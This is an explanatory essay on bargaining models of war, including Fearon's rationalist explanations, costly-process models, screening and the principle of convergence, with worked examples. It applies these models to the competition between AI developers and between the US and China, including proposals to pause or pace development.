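# Models of bargaining during war, applied to the race to build advanced AI

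## War as a form of bargaining, and how an AI race might resemble it

Bargaining models of war are theories from political science and economics that treat armed conflict as part of a negotiation. Two rivals want the same thing, say a province, and each can accept a share of it or fight for more. The theories are meant to explain why rivals ever fight, when a deal would have spared lives and money. The newer ones are also meant to explain why rivals fight for a while and then stop. The race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question. A few companies, and behind them the United States and China, are competing to build more capable systems, at great cost and with some risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. Some of the people leading the race have said that they would rather slow down together. Perhaps the race could end as many wars do, once the rivals have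 learned enough about each other to settle. Or perhaps each will wait for the other to stop first, or no promise to stop will be credible.

Scholars traditionally explained a war by finding what someone wanted badly enough to fight for, such as territory, status or markets. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe the move away from that approach as a change of paradigm in the study of international relations. As confirmation, they say that the new view now dominates textbooks, citing Lake's own. Most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive is not enough to explain a war. An explanation has to show why a particular pair could not settle.

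### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, D and S, both want a prize worth 100. D is dissatisfied with the present division of the prize, and S is satisfied with it. If they fight, D wins the whole prize with probability 60% and S with probability 40%, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to D and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to S. Those values add up to 80, which is less than the value of the prize by 20, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives D more than 50 and leaves S more than 30 is better for both than war, so D's share can lie anywhere between 50 and 70. That interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to continuing the contest.

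The argument comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). If the prize is scaled to 1, *p* is side A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting, then the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs. A stronger state should therefore get a better deal, but its strength is not a reason for war, because the range moves without closing. If D has a 90% chance of winning, for example, the range shifts up to between 80 and 100 but is still 20 wide.

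Both war values in the example are positive, so each government could truthfully tell its citizens that the war was worth fighting. Historians often end their explanation there. Fearon objects that this does not explain why they fought, because a war can be better than nothing for both sides and still worse for both than a deal they could have signed beforehand.

His result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, and both sides know it exists, even if they don't know its value. Second, neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (If both are risk-averse, a bargaining range exists even when war is free.) Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

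Now suppose S is more optimistic. S thinks D's chance of winning is only 35%, which puts its own at 65%, so S values war at 65 − 10 = 55. D still wants at least 50. Together they want 105 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. A deal is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of victory exceed 100% by more than the combined cost of war. Here the estimates, 60% and 65%, exceed it by 25 points, and the combined cost is only 20. Sanchez-Pages, in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, derives the corresponding condition for a war that destroys a fixed fraction of the prize: the more the war would destroy, the more optimism it takes to rule out a deal. He applies this to the Cold War, arguing that a nuclear war would have left so little to win that some acceptable settlement surely existed.

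### Why rivals miss a deal that both would prefer

Fearon borrows from the game theorist John Harsanyi the principle that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability. If D and S are rational and still disagree about the odds, one of them must know something the other does not. A fact of this sort about one side, such as its strength or its cost of fighting, is that side's "type". But the two sides could share what they know, reach a common estimate and find the range again. So ignorance alone does not cause the war, and something must be stopping them from sharing their information.

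Fearon argues that each state has a motive to misrepresent how hard it would fight. Suppose one state can announce how hard it would resist before the other decides how much to take. If the announcement carries no risk or sacrifice, a timid state and a fierce one will both say whatever makes their opponent take the least. The opponent therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war doesn't change. To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker or less willing state would not want to do, such as mobilizing its army, but actions like that can start the war they were meant to prevent.

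The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is his best case. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better informed because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved an army that few foreigners had seen fight. Japan could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and an explanation detailed enough to convince them would have given away the plan of attack.

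Private information can also cause a war between states that agree on how strong each of them is. Suppose that, in the example, S does not know whether war would cost D 10 or 30. D will refuse anything under 50 if its cost is low, but will accept 30 if its cost is high. S can offer 50, which avoids war and leaves S with 50. Or it can offer 30, which leaves S with 70 if D's cost is high but leads to a war worth 30 to S if D's cost is low. If S thinks the high cost is more likely than the low one, the lower offer gives it more on average, so it knowingly risks war.

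A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets. A deal that both sides want fails because at least one of them will later gain by breaking it, and nobody can hold it to its word. Fearon's main case is preventive war. As an illustration, suppose the prize pays 1 every year for ever, and each side values next year's payout at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. D's chance of winning a war is 40% this year and 60% from next year on, and war costs S 1. If S fights now, it expects 6 − 1 = 5. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 4 − 1 = 3 to it, so D will then offer it only 3, which is worth 2.7 today. Even if D hands over all of this year's payout, S gets only 3.7 by waiting, so it attacks. D would gladly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but S knows that D would then gain by breaking the promise. In general, war follows when *δp*<sub>2</sub>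 − *p*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *δ* is the discount factor, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the declining side's cost of war. Fearon points out that S need not fear a later attack by D to choose war, because it is trying to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once D is stronger.

Surprise attack can create the same difficulty. If striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war (20 points in the first example), every split gives at least one side an incentive to attack. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, and thinks it more likely to make other causes worse by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

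His remaining explanation, which he finds the least convincing, is that the prize may be indivisible. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example. But states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other matters, and in principle they can draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of the prize without the fighting, but the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

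### What one side knows and what nobody knows

Private information is something one side knows and the other does not, such as how good a company's unreleased model is. It is easy to confuse with shared uncertainty, which is something neither side knows. The danger of AI systems a few years from now is mostly a shared uncertainty, although a developer may have seen worrying test results that its rivals have not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race, collects published estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which range from medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers to 75 percent for development at full speed. The estimates differ partly because they measure somewhat different things, but no developer could settle how dangerous future systems will be by disclosing what it knows.

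Harsanyi's principle implies that people who have seen the same evidence should not disagree so much. Sanchez-Pages thinks the principle is too strict, since advisers inside an organization can distort the information that reaches its leaders, and a leader whose own survival is at stake may judge the odds differently. He adds that the source of the optimism hardly matters to the bargaining, because incompatible expectations can leave no settlement that both sides would accept.

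Shared uncertainty may be what makes a deal attractive, and does not by itself prevent one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about agreements made before AI transforms the world, describes a case where the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Both believe that each side has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer check its holder. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both sides value every tenfold increase in resources equally, that gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would guarantee them 5,000 each. The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become less even, and once one side's chance of winning passes about 92%, that side would prefer the gamble to an equal split.

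Learning therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. New evidence can bring rivals closer to a deal when private information is what prevents them from agreeing. But if the deal is a kind of mutual insurance against an unknown future, evidence about who is going to win removes the favorite's reason to sign. What competitors learn during an AI race could have either effect.

### From a costly lottery to a costly process

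In Fearon's basic model, the sides bargain, and if they fail they fight a war, which is modeled as a single random draw that decides who takes everything. This is a costly-lottery model, in which choosing war ends the bargaining. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight. Sanchez-Pages cites a figure of about 65% for the share of interstate wars that end in a negotiated settlement. Wagner's share is probably higher because a state that surrenders with an army still in the field has also agreed to stop, even without a negotiated settlement.

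Wagner saw two ways to interpret the lottery and objected to both, in a passage quoted at length in Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' notes. The lottery might represent a fight to the finish, but almost no real wars are fought that way. Or it might summarize what each side expects from the war as a whole, including the eventual settlement and the costs along the way. This second reading fits real wars but doesn't explain them, because it leaves out where the expectations came from.

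Wagner wanted a single model of how wars start and how they stop. In a costly-process model, which other authors also call bargaining while fighting, war is a series of battles, and the sides can settle between battles. In Wagner's version, they take turns making offers, each period of fighting brings losses, and they fight to the finish if they never agree. When both sides know all the relevant numbers, no war occurs, because the threatened side makes the necessary concession at the start. Fighting begins only when the two sides have different expectations about how a fight to the finish would go. Wagner compares limited fighting to an experiment that tests one side's hypothesis against the other's. Battle results change the sides' beliefs until some settlement is acceptable to both.

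Lake and Wan regard this extension as one of the theory's successes. If a particular obstacle caused a war, the war should end when that obstacle goes away, so researchers can ask whether any given event, such as a lost battle or a new leader, helped to remove it. They also say the main challenge to the theory is whether leaders are rational enough for it to apply. The same doubt would apply to any use of the models outside war.

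### Reading an AI race as a war

A race to build AI looks more like a process than a lottery, because it goes on for years, rivals see at least some of each other's results, and they could come to terms at any point. The closest thing to a formal treatment is *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop. The further the leader goes, the higher the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms choose any speed at every moment, including pausing and restarting. Both papers suggest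 that the results may also apply to the United States and China. But neither models bargaining while fighting, because the firms choose when to stop or how fast to go and don't negotiate terms.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) stays closer to Fearon, adapting his signaling games to two states, one of which is about to gain a decisive advantage. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to override the other's sovereignty. This private information is also a type, but it concerns intentions, while types in the war models usually concern strength or the cost of war.

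AI firms have already exchanged something like an offer. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By Fearon's standard this is cheap talk, because the speakers gave up little by saying it and named no terms.

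The US and Chinese governments have taken more formal steps, but none of them limits how fast anyone develops AI. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI* (2026), which urged the two countries to discuss slowing development so that safety work can keep up ("pacing"), as opposed to developing AI as fast as possible ("racing"). Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the summit later that month produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep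 humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The harm from continuing an AI race is easier to identify. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would divert resources to less useful AI work, cause conflict between great powers, and threaten even the winning state's survival.

No one seems to have published the whole comparison, so most of the pairings below are inferences from these separate pieces. Firms and states have separate columns because governments can enforce contracts between firms, while no higher authority can enforce agreements between states. Each entry is a possible counterpart to a feature of war, and the last column lists what would have to be true for it to play the same role.

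| In war | Between firms | Between states | What would have to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | A model release, a benchmark result, a large customer won or lost? | A leap by one country's developers, or an export ban that fails to slow them? | Can both sides see the result, and does it tell them who would win the whole race? |
| Offer | "We will pause if you do"? | A proposal for limits at a summit? | Does it contain terms that the rival could accept or refuse? |
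| Cost of fighting | Spending on chips and staff, and a share of the common hazard? | Misdirected resources, a greater risk of war, danger to the state itself? | Does each side feel the cost while the race is still on? |
| Military collapse | A firm that runs out of money or falls too far behind, or a disaster that ends every firm's profits? | A rival's decisive advantage, or a disaster that strikes both? | Does one side's collapse hand the prize to the other? |
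| Ceasefire | A pause in development that either firm can end? | A temporary halt on both sides? | Can each side tell that the other has stopped? |
| Settlement | A lasting mutual limit on development? | A treaty limit, perhaps with an agreed division of future resources? | Would both sides still keep to it after one had pulled ahead? |

The row on collapse covers two different kinds of collapse. When an army collapses, the other army wins, and the models of war depend on this because each side's bargaining power comes from its chance of winning the prize. A firm that drops out of the AI race, or a state that falls hopelessly behind, fits this pattern well enough. The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model does not, because it leaves no prize for the survivor to collect. Bargaining between two sides who might both lose everything could be quite different from bargaining between a likely winner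 and a likely loser.

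## How fighting moves rivals toward a settlement

Wagner compared limited war to an experiment but, as Slantchev notes in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (2002), did not work out how rational states would behave in his model. Other political scientists soon solved similar models. In each, fighting continues until one side makes an offer that the other prefers to another battle. The models differ mainly in whether the sides learn what to offer from the enemy's answers to earlier offers, from the results of battles, or from both.

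### A sequence of rising offers

In *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004), only S, the satisfied side, makes offers. In each round, S proposes a division of the prize to D, the dissatisfied side. If D accepts, the contest ends. If D refuses, the two sides can fight. Both lose something by fighting, and either army may collapse. A side whose army collapses loses the whole prize. If both armies survive, S makes another offer in a new round.

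S does not know how strong D is. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 100 and that each round of fighting reduces each side's payoff by 3. In each round, D's army has a 10% chance of collapsing if D is strong and a 30% chance if D is weak. If D's army holds, S's army has a 25% chance of collapsing. (Powell's model is more general.) Fighting to the finish is then worth 60 to a strong D and about 31 to a weak one. If S knew whether D was strong or weak, it would offer just that much, D would accept, and nobody would fight.

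Since S doesn't know, it has a choice. It can offer 60 immediately, which either type will accept, and keep 40 for itself. Or it can open with a lower offer that only a weak D would take. The lower offer can't be as low as 31, because a weak D could refuse it and pretend to be strong. S would then offer 60 in the next round, provided both armies were still standing. To a weak D, the bluff is worth

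−3 + 0.7 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60) = 46.

The −3 is what D loses by fighting a battle, and 0.7 is the chance that D's army survives it. The bracket covers what can happen next. Either S's army collapses and D takes everything, or S's army holds and D gets its 60. S therefore has to open with an offer of 46. A strong D rejects this offer because it is more likely to survive the battle and values fighting on at 60.

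If D is equally likely to be weak or strong, S does better by trying the lower offer first. S keeps 54 if D is weak. If D is strong, S has to fight a round before it can offer 60, which leaves it with an expected 34. The average is 44, compared with the 40 S would keep by offering 60 at the start. If S thought the chance of a weak D was below 30%, it would do better to offer 60 immediately.

This is screening, which means learning a rival's type by making offers that weaker types accept and stronger types refuse. S loses from not knowing D's type, partly through concessions and partly through war. The weak D gains, getting 46 instead of the 31 it would have got if S had known its type.

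When S is more confident that D is weak, it starts lower and raises its offers in more steps. If it thinks a weak D is twice as likely as a strong one, its best sequence of offers is about 39, then 46, then 60. A weak D accepts the 39 about 72% of the time and otherwise holds out for the 46. If a weak D always accepted the 39, S would treat any refusal as proof of strength and jump straight to 60, and a weak D that expected 60 would no longer settle for 39.

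### Learning from refusals and from survival

Refusing an offer and surviving a battle are both evidence that D is strong, because weak types accept more offers and their armies collapse more often. In the last example, S starts with a 33% probability that D is strong. That probability rises to 64% when D refuses an offer of 39 and to 70% when D's army then survives a battle, so most of what S learns comes from the refusal.

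The learning that comes from battle follows a simple rule. Let *k* and *k*′ be two possible values for D's risk of collapse per round. Each round that D survives multiplies the odds of *k* over *k*′ by (1 − *k*)/(1 − *k*′), so *r* rounds multiply them by

((1 − *k*)/(1 − *k*′))<sup>*r*</sup>.

S's risk of collapse cancels out of the odds because it is the same whichever D it is fighting. If D's risk is either 10% or 30%, each round that D survives multiplies the odds that its risk is 10% by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The table starts from even odds and leaves out anything S might learn from refusals. Its last column gives the chance that D's army lasts that long, assuming S's army never collapses.

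| Rounds D has survived | Odds that D is strong | Probability that D is strong | Chance that D lasts this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% | 54% |
| 5 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 38% |
| 10 | 12.3 to 1 | 93% | 19% |

After five rounds, S should put the probability that D is strong at about 78%. But in 62% of such wars D's army would already have collapsed, leaving nobody to make an offer to. S learns slowly from battles compared with how quickly battles end wars. If D refuses an offer of 46, however, S learns immediately that D is strong, because no weak D would refuse it. If AI developers never make each other offers definite enough to refuse, they will have only the slower way of learning.

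### When offers come faster than battles

Armies take time to assemble, and diplomats can exchange many proposals in the meantime. Powell finds that when S can make offers very quickly, the outcome depends on what S is uncertain about. If S is uncertain about D's costs, the two sides can settle by talking before any battle. If S is uncertain about D's power, S either makes a generous offer immediately or risks a battle.

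In the earlier example about costs, S gambled on an offer of 30, although a D with low costs would accept nothing under 50. The gamble made sense because S could make only one offer. Suppose S now has time to make a second. If D refuses 30, S can either fight, which is worth 30 to S, or raise its offer to 50, which leaves S with 50. S will raise the offer. A D with high costs can foresee this, so it refuses 30 as well. Since neither type of D will accept the low offer, S might as well offer 50 at the beginning.

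Uncertainty about power is different because S's own prospects in a war depend on which D it faces. In the example with the collapsing armies, fighting to the finish is worth about 57 to S against a weak D and about 22 against a strong one. If a weak D is twice as likely, the average is about 45. Offering the 60 that a strong D demands would leave S with only 40, so S would rather fight. S knows that a weak D loses nothing by refusing offers in talks, so more talking won't help S tell which D it faces. Surviving a battle is better evidence that D is strong, because a weak D is less likely to survive one. S will offer 60 without any fighting only if it already thinks D is quite likely to be strong.

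Fearon and Jin note in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021) that quick offers lead to quick settlements in standard models of buyers and sellers. But they show that wars in which military capability is hidden can last a long time even when offers come quickly.

Slantchev, describing an earlier version of Powell's paper, writes that the main results of the older costly-lottery models generally hold when war is modeled as a process. States still fight because one of them is badly informed and unwilling to concede enough to be sure of avoiding war. The process model also explains how they stop fighting.

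### War as a count of objectives

In Powell's model an army either stands or collapses, so S can only grow more pessimistic while the war continues. Real armies win and lose battles without collapsing. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) presents a model in which armies can do this and both sides make offers.

In one model of bargaining during war, two players hold a row of ten forts between them. Player 1 proposes a division of the prize. If player 2 refuses, they fight a battle over one fort, and then player 2 makes a proposal. If player 1 refuses, they fight again. A player that loses all its forts loses the war, and the other player takes the whole prize. Player 1 wins each battle with the same probability, *p*. The forts matter only because holding them brings a player closer to victory.

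A small advantage in battle can become a large one in the war. If player 1 wins 60% of battles and starts with five forts out of ten, it will win a fight to the finish about 88% of the time. If it starts with two forts, its chance is still about 57%. The terms of a settlement therefore depend on how strong the sides are and how many forts each holds when they sign.

Slantchev first supposes that both sides know *p*. He proves that player 1 then makes an offer that player 2 accepts immediately, so there is no war. The offer gives player 2 exactly what it could expect from refusing, fighting one battle and making its own proposal. Battles are still a matter of luck, but both sides can allow for that in the terms, so luck alone is no reason to fight. In this model, a side that wins a battle asks for more, but the loser has become willing to give more, and both still want to save the cost of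 the next battle. The winner's growing demands therefore don't prolong the war, as people often say they do.

The result depends on the forts having no value in themselves. In an earlier model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, the sides valued the forts they held, and in some positions both preferred to keep fighting even though neither had any secrets. This could be a serious difference between war and an AI race. In the race, the nearest thing to winning a fort is releasing a better model, and developers make money from that whether or not it leads to a settlement.

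Slantchev then assumes that only player 2 knows *p*. Player 1 thinks its enemy may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, and it revises these beliefs after every battle, becoming more optimistic when it wins and less when it loses. Neither side can fake a battle result, so a weak state can copy a strong one's demands for a while, but it will eventually lose too many battles to be believed. Battle results are still noisy evidence, because a strong army can lose battles by chance. A run of battles can make it very unlikely that player 2 is strong, but can never rule it out. A refused offer can rule out any type that would certainly have accepted it.

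Slantchev concludes that a state usually learns more from negotiation than from combat. He thinks Wagner overrated the battlefield as a source of information, since events are so hard to interpret in the middle of a war. He also suggests that governments at war are so reluctant to talk because their proposals would reveal too much. He admits that his model may exaggerate how much states learn from negotiation, because it requires a side that refuses an offer to make a counteroffer, while a real government can refuse and say nothing.

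### The principle of convergence

Slantchev derives what he calls the principle of convergence from this model. Fighting is useful to the two sides only while it can change what they believe. Once their expectations are close enough, they settle, because the harm from another battle would outweigh the value of what they could learn from it.

Rivals can settle once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who will win. If both think that one side has a 70% chance of eventual victory, they can sign terms that reflect those odds, and neither has to regard itself as beaten. Slantchev's condition is easier to meet than the one other writers had proposed, which was that the military trend must become clear to everyone. It also fits the many wars that ended in a settlement while the outcome was still in doubt.

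A state can go to war without expecting to win. In the example with the collapsing armies, a weak D would win a fight to the finish only 37% of the time. It sometimes refuses an offer of 39 anyway, because S might mistake it for a strong D and offer more. Fearon had to explain how both sides could be optimistic about winning. Slantchev replies that they don't both need to be, so long as the stronger side somewhat overestimates its enemy's strength.

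Patience makes these wars longer, because a patient state is more willing to fight a battle now to get better terms for years afterward. Slantchev infers that stable governments, which can think further ahead, will be harder to settle with. In many theories of cooperation, by contrast, patience makes a state cooperate more, because it wants to protect the benefits of cooperating later. Wide uncertainty about the enemy's strength also makes wars longer. A state may find it worth fighting several battles to learn which enemy it faces if the possible enemies differ greatly in strength, but not even one if they are nearly equal.

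All of this assumes that a signed settlement will hold. Slantchev says so in a footnote, adding that a state would have more trouble settling if its concessions weakened it against further demands.

### A correction to the proof

The published paper described one sequence of events. Player 1 opens with an offer that only a weak enemy accepts. If player 2 refuses, they fight a battle. A moderately strong enemy then makes a reasonable counteroffer, which player 1 accepts. A very strong enemy instead makes an outrageous demand, only to show that it can withstand more fighting. After one more battle, player 1 knows that it faces the very strong enemy and offers terms that match the enemy's strength. According to Proposition 2, sufficiently patient players would behave this way.

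Slantchev (2006) corrects an error, pointed out by Yoji Sekiya, in a proof in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. The error concerns how player 1 responds to a reasonable counteroffer. Only a moderately strong enemy would make one, so player 1 should infer that its enemy is only moderately strong and insist on better terms. In the original proof, player 1 stayed unsure and accepted less. Under the corrected reasoning, a moderately strong enemy has to make a large concession if it reveals itself. If it is patient, it does better to imitate a very strong enemy by making an outrageous demand and fighting another battle.

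Slantchev illustrates this with a war over ten objectives. Player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that its enemy, player 2, is the strong type, against which it would win only 15% of battles, and a 90% chance that player 2 is the weaker type, against which it would win 75%. Suppose player 1 holds six of the ten objectives. When it is player 1's turn to propose, it keeps 35% of the prize and offers 65% to player 2, even though player 2 is very probably the weaker type. If it offered less, the weaker type could refuse, fight one battle and collect the terms meant for the strong type. When it is player 2's turn, the weaker type could get 26% by making an honest offer that player 1 would accept. It demands everything instead, because fighting a battle and waiting for player 1's next proposal is worth 56% on average.

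Both types make that demand, so player 1 learns nothing from it. Winning the battle lowers player 1's estimate of the probability that its enemy is strong from 10% to about 2%, and losing raises it to about 27%. Player 1 then makes an offer that only the weaker type will accept, and learns from the response which type it has been fighting.

Player 1 doesn't always need to learn whether its enemy is strong or weak. If it held six objectives and thought the chance of a strong enemy was above 30%, it would stop testing and offer the terms a strong enemy would require, which a weak one would also accept. This is an example of the principle of convergence. Player 1 can settle while it still thinks its enemy is probably weak, because it expects to lose more by testing further than it would gain.

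The corrected behavior depends on how patient the players are. When they are very impatient, all types of enemy make the same acceptable offer and there is little or no fighting. When they are moderately patient, the types may reveal themselves through their counteroffers, as in the original paper, although Slantchev warns that the conditions for this may be restrictive. When they are patient, all types make the same unacceptable demand, and with three types the war can last three battles before player 1 finishes screening them. That is a short war, but Slantchev says each additional type would take more fighting to identify.

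He maintains that all the substantive conclusions of his paper still hold. Beliefs still converge, patience still prolongs the war, and player 1 still learns more from negotiating than from fighting. However, the last conclusion now has narrower support. Player 2's counteroffers revealed a good deal in the original version, but in the corrected version they reveal nothing when the players are patient, so player 1 learns from negotiating only by making offers and seeing whether player 2 refuses them.

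The new result also relies on Slantchev's assumption that if player 2 unexpectedly made an acceptable offer, player 1 would take it as a sign of weakness and demand more. If player 1 drew no conclusion from the surprise, the weaker type could get a good deal by settling immediately, and the pattern of outrageous demands would break down. Slantchev's assumption is more natural, but it means that part of the fighting happens because a reasonable offer looks weak.

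### Exhaustion and stubborn disagreement

Filson and Werner's 2002 model also includes the resources that fighting uses up. Each side has a limited stock, every battle consumes some of it, and a side loses when its stock falls below a certain level. The attacker makes all the offers without knowing how good the defender is at winning battles. War begins when the attacker underestimates the defender, which then fights to show that it need not concede so much. The screening is much like that in Powell's model, but the balance of power changes during the war, so an offer that is too low before a battle may be more than enough after it.

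To solve their model, Filson and Werner had to assume resources so scarce that the war could last no more than two battles. The model is therefore better evidence about how wars begin than about how lengthy wars end. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they describe the environments in their earlier papers as simple.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, change a more basic assumption about why the sides disagree. In the models of Powell and Slantchev, they disagree because one side knows something that the other doesn't. Smith and Stam instead assume that both sides have the same information but start the war with different beliefs about who would win, and that each revises its beliefs as the results come in.

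Suppose A and B agree that the better army wins 60% of battles, but disagree about which army is better. A is 80% sure that its own army is better, while B thinks there is a 20% chance of that. When A has won four more battles than it has lost, A's confidence has risen to 95% and B's estimate to 56%. When A is eight battles ahead, the figures are 99% and 86%, and a deal should be much easier to find. But if victories and defeats balance out, the two sides remain as far apart as when they started, however many battles they have fought.

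Smith and Stam find that later disputes between the same two countries are less likely to turn violent if their last war was long. If the countries do fight again, the longer and costlier the old war was, the shorter the new one tends to be. A natural explanation is that a long war leaves the two sides with less to disagree about.

In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) object to assuming that countries start with different beliefs without explaining why. They argue that attributing war to such unexplained differences is close to claiming that countries fight because they like to. They would keep Harsanyi's principle and trace every disagreement to a difference in what the two sides have seen or been taught. They also show that the principle is less restrictive than Smith and Stam supposed, because two rational sides can hear the same news and end up disagreeing more.

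Fey and Ramsay's example has six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6. Country A would win a war in situations 1 and 2, and the true situation is 2. A knows that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, while B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a one in three chance of winning. Both then learn that situation 3 is false. A had already ruled it out, so its estimate doesn't change, but B's estimate of A's chances rises to one half. Battle results could likewise make rivals' estimates diverge for a time. Fey and Ramsay note that when the number of possibilities is limited, as it is here, the two sides will eventually agree if they learn enough.

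Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, answer that their approach is useful for the question they set out to study, how rational rivals who disagree might come to settle during a war. Fey and Ramsay's complaint is strong against a theory of why wars start, but this defense seems fair because a theory of how wars stop can take the initial disagreement as given.

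The reason rivals disagree affects how useful it is for them to negotiate. When B has private information, A can learn something about B's strength from B's refusal of an offer. When A and B merely have different theories of the world, and each knows the other's, A learns from a refusal only that B still believes what A already knew it believed. Slantchev criticizes Smith and Stam for having their players ignore each other's bargaining behavior, but rivals of this kind may have little to learn from that behavior. They would have to wait to learn from events which of them was right.

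## When fighting teaches and the war still continues

Many wars last far longer than one side's lack of information seems to explain. If a war starts because one side is badly informed, it should end once that side has had time to learn. Since the Second World War, the median war between states has lasted about three and a half months and the longest about ten years, while the median civil war has lasted eight years and the longest more than sixty. Fearon and Jin, who give these figures, ask why enemies who could exchange offers at any time take so long to agree. They argue that the delay depends on whether one side is hiding its costs or its strength.

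### Hidden costs and hidden strength

In the model, a government and a rebel group dispute a prize such as territory or tax revenue. The government makes all the offers. Each time the rebels refuse one, the fighting goes on, and either side may win outright before the next offer. Only the rebels know whether they are weak or strong.

The table shows how long such wars last, once they have begun, if the government is at first 75% sure that the rebels are weak. In the first five rows, a war without negotiation would last a year on average before one side won. In the last two, the government would need three years on average to crush a weak group and could never crush a strong one.

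| What the government doesn't know | Offers | Average war | Longest possible war | Wars that end in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels' costs | Monthly | 2 months | 3 months | 84% |
| The rebels' costs | Daily | Under 3 days | 3 days | 99% |
| Their costs, and whether their chance in a fight to the finish is 49% or 51% | Monthly | 4 months | 9 months | 65% |
| Their costs, and whether their chance is 49% or 51% | Daily | 3 months | 7 months | 73% |
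| Their costs, and whether their chance is 25% or 75% | Monthly | 1 year | 5 years | 3% |
| Whether it can ever crush them | Monthly | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 69% |
| Whether it can ever crush them | Weekly | 3.0 years | 8.5 years | 73% |

If the government is unsure only about the rebels' costs of fighting, the war's length falls almost to zero as the government makes offers more often, much as Powell found for offers made between battles. But if the government doesn't know whether the rebels' chance of winning is 49% or 51%, the average war lasts three months even with an offer every day.

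As in Powell's model, strength is different because it also affects what fighting is worth to the side making the offers. In the earlier example of the collapsing armies, a weak D would settle for 31, and S would give it as much as 43 to avoid fighting on. A strong D would insist on 60, and S would give it as much as 78. S's offer of 46 falls in the gap between these two bargaining ranges. Only a weak D accepts 46, so when D accepts, S learns that it has kept 54 when fighting on was worth 57. Used-car buyers have the same problem, because a seller who gladly takes the price probably knows something bad about the car.

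Fearon and Jin capture this with the ratio

*A* = (*π* − *w*<sub>w</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>)/(*x*<sub>s</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>),

where *π* is the prize, *w*<sub>w</sub> is what fighting a weak enemy is worth to the side making the offers, and *x*<sub>w</sub> and *x*<sub>s</sub> are the least that a weak and a strong enemy would accept. If *A* is 1 or more, the offering side never regrets a deal, and fast offers bring a quick peace. In the example *A* is about 0.43. When *A* is below 1 and the offering side starts out confident enough that its enemy is weak, the war can last a long time however fast the offers come.

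S partly hopes that D will refuse an offer in the gap. If a weak D were likely to accept it, S would do better to offer less. A weak D therefore rarely accepts such offers, so S learns little from each refusal and takes a long time to become willing to offer what a strong D demands. As a result, settlements usually come either very early or after a long war.

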